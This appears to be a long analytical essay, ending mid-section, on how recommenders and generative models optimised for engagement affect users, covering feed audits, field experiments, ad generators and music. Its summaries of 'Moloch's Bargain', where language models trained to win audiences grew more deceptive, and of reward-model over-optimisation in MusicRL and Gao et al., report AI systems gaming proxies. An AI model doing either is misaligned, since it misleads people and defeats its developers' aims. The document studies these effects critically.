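A recommender can also serve people badly without exploiting their impulses. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that offers users two items at a time, either of which they can choose or ignore. In the model, most people quite like popular items, while niche items appeal to only a few people, who love them.

If the niche audience is small enough, the platform gets the most clicks by always offering two popular items. A click counts the same whether the person loved the item or just preferred it to nothing, so finding the few enthusiasts brings little reward. An alternative policy starts with one popular item and one niche item, then drops the niche item for people who don't seem interested.

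For a platform that considers only the present visit, this reduces engagement by 10.6 per cent and raises average utility by 29.3 per cent. For one that plans far ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99 per visit, the loss falls to 0.12 per cent and the gain rises to 53.4 per cent. The platform tries niche items only briefly on most people, while enthusiasts benefit for as long as they keep visiting.

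The 53.4 per cent figure depends heavily on how much the enthusiasts benefit. In the model, if one person in a hundred loves the niche, she values its items at 99 and a popular item at 1. Almost all of the average gain goes to enthusiasts like her. The more useful finding is that a platform could try unusual items and lose very little engagement, because most people can still choose the popular item shown beside them. This applies less to an app that plays one video at a time.

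### Teaching the algorithm

Users can try to correct a feed by ignoring what they don't want, but this takes patience. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. The singer's songs keep her listening longer, so an algorithm that maximises engagement will recommend them. She can ignore them, but she then gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

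Let r(b) be the reward she gets from a calm song and r(a) the reward from one of the singer's. If most other listeners want the singer, she will refuse only if she plans ahead by more than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

recommendations. If a calm song is worth 10 and the singer's is worth 5, she needs to look more than two recommendations ahead. If the singer's song is worth 9, she needs to look more than ten ahead. Someone who doesn't plan that far will accept the singer's songs, and the algorithm will keep offering them.

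A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the singer's songs are worth 9 to the listener and keep her listening twice as long as calm ones, and pressing the button takes away 0.5. She then has to look only six recommendations ahead instead of ten, because she can send a clear signal without refusing every song she half enjoys.

The burden is greatest when the two kinds of song are almost equally good, which is also when each wrong recommendation matters least to her. That makes the result less alarming, although small losses can add up over a year of working days. Shirali also assumes that the algorithm responds perfectly to what users do, but real buttons can have much less effect. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, studied more than 20,000 YouTube users in 2022 and found that pressing "Not interested" prevented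 only about 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43 per cent.

### How creators respond

Ranking also affects what people make. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, which encouraged creators to use sexualised and misleading thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time, which gives little credit for a click if the viewer leaves after ten seconds. On TikTok, very short videos remained common after the company lifted its length limit, perhaps because viewers are more likely to finish them and TikTok treats finishing a video as a strong signal.

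*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) shows how clickbait and quality can increase together. In the paper's model, creators compete for engagement, which they can raise by making better content or by using clickbait. Viewers dislike clickbait and will leave if the content isn't good enough to make up for it. A creator who uses more clickbait may therefore also have to improve the content.

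In a simplified version, each unit of clickbait annoys viewers as much as a unit of quality pleases them. A creator who uses three units of clickbait needs three units of quality to keep his audience. If clickbait becomes more expensive to produce and he cuts back to one unit, he can also cut quality to one. Average quality falls, although viewers are no worse off because there is less to annoy them.

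Immorlica and colleagues find that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations, since a random feed gives creators no reason to add tricks. Engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. These results show what can happen under certain assumptions, not how often it happens. They also show that testing a new ranking formula on existing videos can mislead a company, because creators will make different videos once the formula changes.

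### An audit of Twitter's feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) gives the most direct evidence of the gap between what a feed selects and what its users say they want. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from the engagement timeline that Twitter had ranked for each of 806 users, and the first ten from a chronological timeline of the accounts each user followed.

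Participants then reported what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, whether it was political and hostile to the other side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers used the last answer to build a third timeline, ranked by stated preference.

Twitter's ranking amplified anger by 0.47 standard deviations. Among political tweets, 62 per cent in the engagement timeline expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological timeline, and 46 per cent were hostile to the other side, compared with 38 per cent. Participants also said the tweets selected by the algorithm made them feel worse about their political opponents.

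Users slightly preferred the engagement timeline overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. The algorithm was therefore useful for most subjects but served people worse on politics, the subject where conflict attracts the most replies.

The timeline based on stated preferences contained less anger and hostility, but it also tended to remove tweets from users' political opponents. When people say they want less hostility, they may mean they want to hear less from their opponents, which would be a drawback of ranking tweets by survey answers.

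Some of the difference between the timelines had little to do with predicted engagement. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,236 more times in the engagement timelines than in the chronological ones, while the next most amplified account appeared 144 more times. Platformer reported that month that Twitter engineers had deliberately boosted his tweets. Reuters appeared 518 fewer times and the New York Times 394 fewer, but news organisations post constantly, which gives them an advantage in any chronological feed.

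The audit compared ten tweets at one moment, so it can't show how people would feel after a month with each timeline. Guilt may have affected some answers. But the same people answered the same questions about both timelines, which makes the difference on political tweets hard to dismiss.

### Changing the feed in the field

Experiments that change people's feeds can show whether ranking itself keeps them using an app. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

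Aarushi Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a very large experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The experiment showed some users posts at random instead of in ranked order. These users saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts, mainly because those most interested in such posts used the platform less. When those most interested did come across a toxic post, they were more likely to engage with it, and some also moved to other platforms. The ranking had been catering to an interest that users already had, and that interest persisted without it.

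George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested the effect of hostile content more directly by using a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People who saw fewer toxic posts spent less time on the sites and saw fewer adverts. This supports the idea that companies can lose money by removing material that people might prefer not to see, though people may also have spent less time there because hiding posts left them less to read.

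In *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues described an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour, then moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade.

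In a longer test on X in 2023, published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions on some current political issues became more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch, so they still saw their posts in the chronological feed.

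These experiments are strong evidence that ranking increases use. They provide less evidence about satisfaction, because most of them measured political attitudes. They also provide less evidence about entertainment, where the Twitter audit gives some reason to expect ranking to do better.

### Whether a feed can learn to change its users

A recommender might also raise engagement by changing what people like. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks could learn to make people more predictable, because it is easier to find things that predictable people will click on.

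Whether a feed can learn to shift people's tastes depends on how much future viewing its training reward counts. Suppose a woman watches ten minutes of gardening clips a day. She would watch only eight minutes of political arguments a day at first, but fifteen after a week. A system that maximises today's viewing always chooses gardening and gets 300 minutes in 30 days. A system that maximises the month's viewing can learn to choose arguments, which bring 56 minutes in the first week and 345 in the remaining 23 days, or 401 in total. It can learn this without any concept of her tastes if it has enough records of people who were shown each kind of clip over time.

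Simulations show that recommenders can learn to increase engagement by changing users' preferences. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh trained a recommender on simulated readers of political news, and it learned to polarise them early, which made them click more later. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) found that recommenders trained on long-term engagement shifted simulated users' preferences in ways that made them easier to satisfy. Penalising large shifts reduced the problem and still allowed a good deal of engagement. In both studies, the researchers wrote the rules for how users' preferences changed, so whether the results apply to real people depends on whether their tastes are as easy to change.

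Google engineers reported in 2019 that they had used reinforcement learning to recommend videos on YouTube. This kind of training can reward a system for the later effects of its choices, so it could exploit changes in users' tastes. X's published score, by contrast, adds up predicted reactions to each post and has no direct term for how the post will change the user's tastes later. Retraining can still reinforce a taste once it appears, but this is a weaker effect than learning to create one.

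There is no good public evidence that a deployed recommender has learned to change people's tastes in order to increase engagement. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) had almost 9,000 people use a YouTube-like site whose recommendations they had made more or less politically one-sided. The recommendations affected what people watched but had little detectable effect on their opinions. But the sessions were short, and the researchers chose the slant rather than letting a system learn which recommendations would increase later engagement.

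Gauthier's experiment comes closer, since a feed changed whom people followed and some of their opinions, and the effect on whom they followed outlasted the feed. But it doesn't show that the algorithm promoted those accounts because doing so would make people easier to engage. To test that, a platform could randomly assign users to a system trained on immediate engagement or one trained on engagement over several months. It could then offer both groups the same varied selection of videos and check whether their choices differed, and whether the second group's choices had shifted towards whatever kept people watching longest.

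## Generating content to maximise a response

A recommendation feed can only rank videos that somebody has already made. In June 2025, Andrej Karpathy argued that video generators remove this limit. He called the existing combination of human creators and ranking algorithms a very poor optimiser, even though TikTok already holds people's attention well. A generator is a neural network, so a company can adjust it directly towards a target such as watch time, clicks on ads or how far viewers' pupils widen. In a post quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*, Karpathy wrote that companies could "take arbitrary objectives, and crush them with gradient descent". Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, makes many small adjustments that each improve the network's score.

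The argument leaves out a step. Gradient descent has to calculate how a small change to a video would change the score, and nobody can do that for a human viewer. The company first has to train a reward model to predict how people will respond, then optimise the videos against its predictions. This works only as far as those predictions are reliable. Karpathy also made the more modest claim that repeatedly improving the prompts might be enough, even if the generator stays the same.

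The essay that quotes him goes much further. It predicts that AI could make something 10 or 100 times more addictive than anything people now know and raise viewing from three hours a day to twelve, but it doesn't base either figure on a measurement.

### Testing, selecting and training

The weakest method is to A/B test prompts. A company writes two prompts, perhaps identical except that one asks for a close-up in the first second, and keeps whichever gets the stronger response. This requires no machine learning, but it requires many viewers. If 3 per cent of people click on a video and a better prompt raises that to 3.08 per cent, the company needs roughly 700,000 views of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. One person could never generate that many views, so a company that wants to tune videos to a single viewer has to rely mostly on what it has learned from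 others.

A stronger method is to generate many outputs and show only the best, which engineers call best-of-n. Film-makers already do this by hand. The studio Genre.ai generated 300 to 400 clips to get 15 it wanted for one advertisement, according to *AI Video Goes Mainstream*. A company could instead have a reward model choose from thousands of clips, without showing the rejected ones to anyone.

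Social media can also select generated content without any such plan, because people post generated videos and the ranking algorithm promotes the ones that do well. A platform can therefore benefit from a generator it doesn't own. A guest on Latent Space's *The Hyperstitions of Moloch* guessed in 2025 that AI had generated 90 per cent of the videos in a typical short-video feed that week, though she may have been describing her own feed.

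The strongest of the three methods is to train the generator so that high-scoring outputs become common. Developers typically maximise

E[r(x)] − β·KL(π, π_ref)

The terms are as follows:

- x is one output, such as a video, and r(x) is its training reward, which here is the engagement that the reward model predicts.
- π is the probability that the trained generator makes each possible output, and π_ref is the same probability before this training.
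- E[r(x)] is the average reward of the trained generator's outputs.
- KL(π, π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator has moved from where it started. It is the average of ln(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over the trained generator's outputs, and is zero if nothing has changed.
- β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement.

The penalty keeps the outputs coherent and fairly close to the kind of material the reward model was trained on. The objective is highest when the probability of each output is proportional to π_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β). Suppose the original generator produces chair restoration videos and parking argument videos equally often, and the reward model scores the argument videos one point higher. With β at 1, argument videos become 2.7 times as common as chair videos, or 73 per cent of the output. With β at 0.2, they become about 148 times as common,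 and chair videos make up less than 1 per cent of the output.

### When selection reduces satisfaction

Selecting for engagement doesn't necessarily reduce satisfaction. Suppose both follow a normal distribution across videos, with a correlation of 0.5. Of two videos picked at random, the more engaging one would also be the more satisfying about two-thirds of the time. The most engaging of 1,000 videos would, on average, be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in engagement. Its expected satisfaction would be half that, or 1.62 standard deviations above the mean. For the most engaging of a million videos, the figures would be about 4.86 and 2.43, so viewers would benefit from the larger search even if the company ignored satisfaction completely.

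The concern therefore holds only if something else goes wrong. For example, satisfaction might rise with engagement up to a point and then fall. If E is engagement and satisfaction is 1.5E − 0.25E², satisfaction peaks at E = 3, which is roughly the engagement of the most engaging of 450 videos.

The proxy may also make occasional extreme errors. Suppose engagement and satisfaction have a correlation of 0.5 as before, but one video in 10,000 has a fault that makes the app record hours of viewing, whether or not anybody likes the video. A batch of 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a faulty video. A batch of a million will contain about a hundred, so the video with the highest recorded engagement will almost certainly be one of them, and on average it will be no more satisfying than a video picked at random.

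| Videos generated | Engagement of the winner | Satisfaction if the correlation holds | Satisfaction if it peaks and falls | Satisfaction with rare extreme errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.72 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.24 | 1.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 1.38 | 0.00 |

The fourth column uses the winner's average engagement in the formula, which makes satisfaction look very slightly higher than it would be.

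Training can raise engagement scores further than selection can. If the scores start out normally distributed, the objective raises their average by 1/β standard deviations. With β at 0.2, the average output scores 5 standard deviations above the original average, which is higher than the best of a million outputs from the original generator. This assumes that the generator can make such videos and that the reward model still judges them correctly, even though they are unlike any it has seen. Both assumptions become less plausible as the generator moves further from the original.

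A 2022 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found evidence of this kind of over-optimisation in language models. They used a large reward model to stand in for human raters, then trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised answers harder against an imitation, the large model's scores for those answers rose at first and then fell. But these scores are only a substitute for human judgment, and the experiment doesn't show where the peak would be for video.

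### Advertising trained on clicks

The clearest examples of generators trained on recorded behaviour come from advertising. Meta's AdLlama suggests new versions of text that an advertiser has written. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They collected past Facebook ads that differed only in their wording, taught a reward model to prefer the version with the higher click rate, and then trained a language model against that reward model. They used the objective above, with an extra penalty for length because the language model tended to write ads that were too long.

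For ten weeks in 2024, the researchers randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate a curated set of ads. Facebook users clicked on ads from the AdLlama group 6.7 per cent more often, a rise from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent of views. The true improvement could plausibly be from under 1 to about 13 per cent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more versions of their ads, so some of the gain may have come from giving Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from.

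Unlike AdLlama, which learned from old ads, a newer ByteDance system for making TikTok video ads learns from how people respond to its own. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses a strategy, such as re-editing an advertiser's footage or generating new scenes, and then writes instructions for video generators and editing software. The researchers showed users groups of 12 videos for the same product in random order. Once each video had at least 1,000 views, they paired the best performer in the group with the worst. They used about a million of these pairs to train and test a reward model.

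In live tests on TikTok, training on these responses raised the click rate by 2.72 per cent and the conversion rate by 2.63 per cent, compared with the same system before training. ByteDance trained only the model that writes the instructions, not the video generator, so this is closer to Karpathy's more modest claim about improving prompts than to his main one.

Bu and colleagues trained a second reward model on human judgments of quality, because a video that attracts clicks can still be clickbait or have visual faults. They then used both reward models to compare different ways of training the system to write instructions. The figures show how often each version's videos beat those from the system before it had learned from responses.

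| Training reward | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on predicted quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Training on clicks alone didn't make quality worse, and including quality in the reward barely reduced clicks. This is only mildly reassuring, because the system had been trained to score well on the same reward models used to evaluate its videos.

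The two advertising trials show that training on recorded responses can change what real people do. The gains are modest, and they were measured against each company's earlier generator rather than the best ads people could make. The researchers also didn't ask people who clicked whether they were glad they had.

### Competing for a simulated audience

An ad can attract more clicks by being clearer or by being less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them more deceptive. They had small Qwen and Llama models write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. The models then trained on the winning messages. In the variant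 below, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked messages written before and after training for problems.

| Problem | Qwen: share of messages | Llama: share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist campaign language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
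| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Most of the problems became more common even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but the increases were generally small in absolute terms. The best-known result, a 188.6 per cent rise in social media disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's social media posts became more accurate and slightly more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won only 50.5 per cent of contests against the original model, so the deception brought little advantage.

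The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. For elections, it combines results from different models.

Real people took part in only one comparison of sales pitches. They chose the trained Llama model's version over the original in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. If that holds more widely, a company could do much of its searching on simulated people, which would save a lot of money and require far fewer real viewers. But it would also miss problems that the simulated people miss. One pitch from the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A customer might discover the mistake when the case arrived, but both real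 and simulated audiences vote before then.

### Sora and Vibes

In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched a social app for its video generator Sora. Meta had earlier planned AI-run accounts on Facebook and Instagram to make the apps "more entertaining and engaging", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Meta Plans To Crank the Dopamine Machine With Infinite AI-Generated Content*. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview soon after the launch, the engineer Thomas Dimson said the Sora team instead wanted its feed to inspire people to make videos. Dimson, who had worked on Instagram's early ranking system, said companies have a natural incentive to optimise for "blind consumption" because it makes money.

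The Sora app sometimes interrupted people who had watched several similar videos and suggested making one. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, contrasted this with casinos whose curved layouts spare gamblers from deciding where to go next. He said that nearly everyone who got past the invitation stage made a video on the first day, and that people made something on about 70 per cent of return visits. Around 30 per cent posted to the feed. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* interpreted the early enthusiasm as being more about making videos than watching them.

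These accounts don't fit well with the prediction of an irresistible private stream. When the team tried cameo, a feature that lets users put themselves and their friends into videos, it took over their internal feed. Sahai said they wouldn't have launched a feed of AI content that lacked a human feel. If people mainly wanted to see their friends doing absurd things, a generator that optimised videos for each viewer separately would be optimising for the wrong thing.

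But the figures come from OpenAI and cover the app's early days, when it was a novelty. They don't show how long people watched or whether they kept coming back. OpenAI also said that the app used the same model it offered to outside developers, which suggests that it had not tuned the generator for time spent in the app. Sora therefore tested whether people want a feed of generated video, rather than how well an engagement-tuned generator works, so its success or failure would not settle whether Karpathy was right.

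### Cost, noise and sameness

High prices make it hard to optimise video for individuals, but not for large audiences. In 2025, video from Google's Veo 3 generator cost $45 a minute with sound, or $21 without, according to *fun with veo 3 and media generation*. Generating 1,000 ten-second clips with sound to choose the best one would have cost $7,500. No company could spend that on one viewer when even Meta earns about 19 cents a day from each user. But if ten million people watched the chosen clip, generating all 1,000 would cost less than a tenth of a cent per view. Price matters much less for text.

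Noisy feedback is harder to fix by spending more on generation. ByteDance's reward model picked the video with more clicks in only 60.85 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Bu and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's lack of information about individual viewers. Clicks are also an imperfect guide to sales, but Jiang and colleagues used them because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. An optimiser that searches much harder for videos that such a weak model scores highly will increasingly find videos the model overrates instead of videos people want to watch.

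Training can also reduce variety. If the reward model scores each video separately, it can't take into account that the viewer has just watched six videos of parking arguments. The generator will keep making whatever scores highest until people get bored. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ads that perform well may be less creative, and that a platform also needs a varied supply of them. A company could address this by scoring whole sessions, but it would need far more data because each session would count as only one example.

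People may also reject content because a machine made it. In a survey experiment with 800 people, *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that participants chose AI-generated ads over human-made ones 59.1 per cent of the time. When they correctly recognised an ad as AI-generated, they chose it 21.2 percentage points less often, though 29.4 per cent of participants still chose AI content knowing where it came from. Somebody half-watching a feed, rather than comparing ads in a survey, might not notice or care who made a video.

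### Easy appeal

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* argues that AI-generated art is both popular and hollow because it is kitsch. The paper defines kitsch as work that looks like art but aims for mass appeal, through familiar emotions and a polished, conventional style that makes the subject instantly recognisable. Language models first learn to predict the next word, which favours common phrases and themes. Training on human preferences then rewards whatever most people like. On this view, ordinary preference training pushes models towards content with easy appeal, even when developers don't optimise for watch time.

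To test whether readers notice, the researchers chose ten prize-winning stories of about 500 words. GPT-4o summarised the premise of each and wrote a new story from the summary without seeing the original. Then 101 readers compared the pairs without being told who had written which story. They enjoyed the AI story more in 67 per cent of comparisons and found it kitschier in 59.5 per cent. The second figure varied widely with how readers defined kitsch. Those who defined it as emotionally charged content found the AI story kitschier in 85.1 per cent of their judgments, compared with 31.8 per cent for those who defined it as bad art.

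This is decent evidence that GPT-4o's stories were more sentimental than the originals, but weaker evidence that preference training caused this. The researchers didn't test the same model before that training, and a writing competition may reward originality more than the average reader does. They also asked GPT-4o to write from a one-sentence premise, which would leave most writers short of specific details.

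The readers' enjoyment also makes it hard to use the study as evidence that optimised content fails to satisfy people, because the AI stories did better by the usual measure of satisfaction. The researchers object that such stories can't disturb readers or reward them for thinking harder, but asking readers whether they enjoyed a story won't reveal this. Each reader also saw only a handful of these stories, and might have liked them much less after reading fifty.

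## Music tuned to the listener

Music is a good test of how far optimisation can go, because songs are short, people replay them often, and streaming services record every skip. A perfectly engineered song would have to hold a listener's attention better than anything in a catalogue of more than 100 million tracks, even on the fiftieth play. Whether that is possible depends partly on why people enjoy music.

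### Expectation and surprise

A leading explanation is that people enjoy predicting what comes next and finding out whether they were right. Anyone who grew up with pop songs has learned, mostly without noticing, which chords tend to follow which. Researchers measure how unexpected a chord is by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the listener gave it beforehand. The listener's uncertainty just before the chord is the average surprisal of everything that might come next:

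H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose one chord has a 90 per cent chance of coming next and ten others have 1 per cent each. Uncertainty is low, at 0.8 bits. The likely chord has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits, and any of the others has 6.6 bits. In a less predictable passage, one chord has a 30 per cent chance and fourteen others have 5 per cent each. Uncertainty is higher, at 3.5 bits, but the most likely chord has a surprisal of only 1.7 bits.

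In 2019, Vincent Cheung and colleagues calculated the uncertainty and surprise of about 80,000 chords from pop songs, then asked people how pleasant they found the chord sequences without the original melody or words. According to *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal*, listeners most enjoyed a surprising chord when they had felt sure what was coming, like the 1 per cent chord in the first passage, and a fairly expected chord when they had felt unsure, like the 30 per cent chord in the second. Activity in the auditory cortex, amygdala and hippocampus reflected the combination of uncertainty and surprise, while activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, reflected only uncertainty.

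Benjamin Gold and colleagues had already found the same pattern with melodies, and *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* counts Cheung's experiment as an independent replication. But in Scientific American's *Can Your Body’s Response to Music Predict Hit Songs?*, the neuroscientist Stefan Koelsch, who worked with Cheung, says his group could not repeat a 2019 result linking chord predictability to emotion, apparently the one from Cheung's experiment. The idea that expectation matters has wider support than the exact shape of the relationship.

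Even if the shape is right, a composer couldn't build a perfect song by looking up the best next chord. *Bodily maps of uncertainty and surprise in musical chord progression* reports that people respond differently to the same kind of chord change depending on the chords before it.

Surprises also fade with repetition. If a listener updates her expectations by the learning rule for reward prediction errors, with a learning rate of 0.1, a chord she first gives a 1 per cent chance falls from 6.6 bits of surprisal to 1.3 after five hearings and 0.6 after ten. If a generator used its most effective surprise in every verse, she would soon expect it. Yet people still get shivers from songs they know by heart. One explanation is that knowing a particular song doesn't erase a listener's general expectations about chords, so an unusual turn still sounds unusual.

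### Dopamine and musical pleasure

In 2011, Valorie Salimpoor and colleagues scanned the brains of eight people who reliably got goosebumps or a shiver down the spine from music they loved. The researchers injected a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for the same receptors, so the scanner detects less tracer where dopamine is being released. They found dopamine release in the striatum, a region involved in reward, when the music was most arousing. *Play it again, Sam* describes how a second type of scan showed that one part of the striatum, the caudate, was more active while listeners anticipated the peak, and the nucleus accumbens was more active when it came.

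The scans covered only eight people, chosen for their strong reactions, so the results are a poor guide to how somebody responds when half-listening while cooking. The scans also couldn't show that dopamine causes the pleasure. In 2019, Laura Ferreri and colleagues tested this by giving 27 people levodopa (which raises dopamine levels), risperidone (which blocks dopamine receptors) and a placebo in separate sessions. People reported more pleasure from music on levodopa than on risperidone, and were willing to pay more for songs. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* treats this as evidence that dopamine plays a causal role, although it also cites work that found no change in dopamine in several brain areas after music.

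The result doesn't fit easily with the research on wanting and liking, in which rats with almost no dopamine still enjoyed sugar. Perhaps much of the pleasure of a song comes from wanting to hear the next moment, which would make wanting and liking harder to separate in music than in food.

*Music-Evoked Emotions* cites a later study by Salimpoor in which the strength of the connection between two brain regions, the nucleus accumbens and the auditory cortex, predicted whether someone would buy a song. In *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness*, surprises in a piece produced more nucleus accumbens activity in people who were enjoying the piece more. A company therefore can't assume that surprise will work equally well on everyone.

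### Auditory cheesecake

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker called music "auditory cheesecake". Cheesecake is rich in the sugar and fat that people evolved to like, and Pinker suggested that music similarly stimulates several abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech and recognising emotion in a cry.

If Steven Pinker is right that music is "auditory cheesecake", it is already a supernormal stimulus, and musicians have been improving it for thousands of years. This would partly support the concern about engineered music, because it would mean that sound can give intense pleasure without meeting any need. It would also make a dramatic improvement less likely, since generated music would be competing with music that is already very good at giving pleasure.

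Others think music evolved because it was useful. Patrick Savage and colleagues argued in 2021 that singing and dancing together helps people form and keep social bonds. In the same year, Samuel Mehr and colleagues argued that music began as a signal that is hard to fake. A group that performs in close coordination shows outsiders that its members have spent time together and can cooperate, and a parent who sings to a baby shows that they are paying attention to it. *The evolution of music and human social capability* also emphasises music's social side, describing how performers draw on many mental abilities to reach an audience.

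Music exists in every society researchers have examined closely, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because a very appealing invention could spread everywhere too. People could also have started using music for social purposes long after they began making it for pleasure.

The dispute matters for engineered music because a stream made for one listener would lack much of what the social accounts describe. A listener may value a song because her friends know the words, or because she believes the singer went through something similar. A service could learn from her skips how early she likes the chorus, but other people wouldn't know a song made only for her, so she couldn't sing it with a crowd.

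### Why a perfect track would not stay perfect

Many psychologists believe that liking for a song follows an inverted U, rising with the song's complexity or familiarity up to a point and then falling. Anthony Chmiel and Emery Schubert reviewed 57 studies of musical preference in 2017 and judged the results of 50 to be compatible with this pattern. That is a fairly loose test, because a study that finds only a rise may show the first half of the curve or may show that liking keeps rising.

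Repetition has clearer effects. In 2004, Karl Szpunar and colleagues played people excerpts of music up to 32 times. People who listened closely liked the excerpts more at first and then less, while those who heard them in the background during another task liked them more as the repetitions increased. People may therefore tire sooner of a song that holds their attention than of one they barely notice.

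A service that generates music could avoid this by switching, before the listener tires of a song, to a new one that keeps most of what she liked. It would then be optimising a sequence of songs, so no single track would have to be perfect. But it would have to work out how much to change each time, and people can get bored with a style as well as with a song.

Differences between listeners are an even bigger limit on how well one song could suit everyone. Kondoh, Etani and colleagues (2025), in *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists*, asked each of 24 people for three songs that gave them chills, then played them those songs and three that another participant had chosen. People averaged 20.7 chills and a pleasure rating of 86 out of 100 for their own songs, compared with 6.7 and 57 for the other person's. Participants had chosen every song because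 it gave them chills, so a poor selection of music can't explain the gap, which is probably due partly to familiarity and partly to taste. At the extreme, a few per cent of people seem to get little or no pleasure from any music, although they enjoy other things normally.

### Training on listeners' choices

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest published experiment in tuning a music generator to human preferences. The experiment started with MusicLM, which turns a written description into audio. Google let the public try MusicLM, which produced two 20-second clips for each request. Users could award a trophy to the clip they preferred, for any reason.

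The researchers collected about 300,000 of these choices, trained a reward model on them, and used it to tune the generator. They tuned another version to improve two automatic scores, one for sound quality and one for how well the music matched the description. A third version learned from the automatic scores first and then from users' choices. People with experience of many musical styles compared the results for 101 descriptions.

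| Training reward | Wins against the original generator, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| Sound quality and match to description | 83% |
| Users' choices | 74% |
| Both, one after the other | 87% |

All three versions were clearly better than the original, but users' choices on their own did no better than the automatic scores. This may be because the researchers asked the people judging the results to consider sound quality and the match to the description, while the users hardly seemed to care about either. Users preferred the clip with the better sound only 53.3 per cent of the time, and the one that matched their request more closely 51.6 per cent of the time.

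The reward model predicted users' choices correctly in 60 per cent of pairs, close to the accuracy of ByteDance's model for video ads. Members of the team who listened to 156 pairs also agreed with the users 60 per cent of the time. Cideron and colleagues take this as a sign of how subjective music is, but a model might still do better. If listeners split 72 to 28 on every pair, two random listeners would agree about 60 per cent of the time, but a model that always picked the more popular clip would be right 72 per cent of the time. A model would need information about the individual listener to exceed that.

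The researchers also found that the generator began to exploit errors in the user-preference model in fewer than 2,000 training steps, whereas optimising the automatic scores took around 10,000. Over-optimising made the music match the descriptions much less well.

### A higher score with less variety

In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) tested a similar method on a much smaller generator that writes piano music. For the training reward, they used a model from Meta that predicts how much people would enjoy a ten-second audio clip. Training took 50 minutes on one graphics card.

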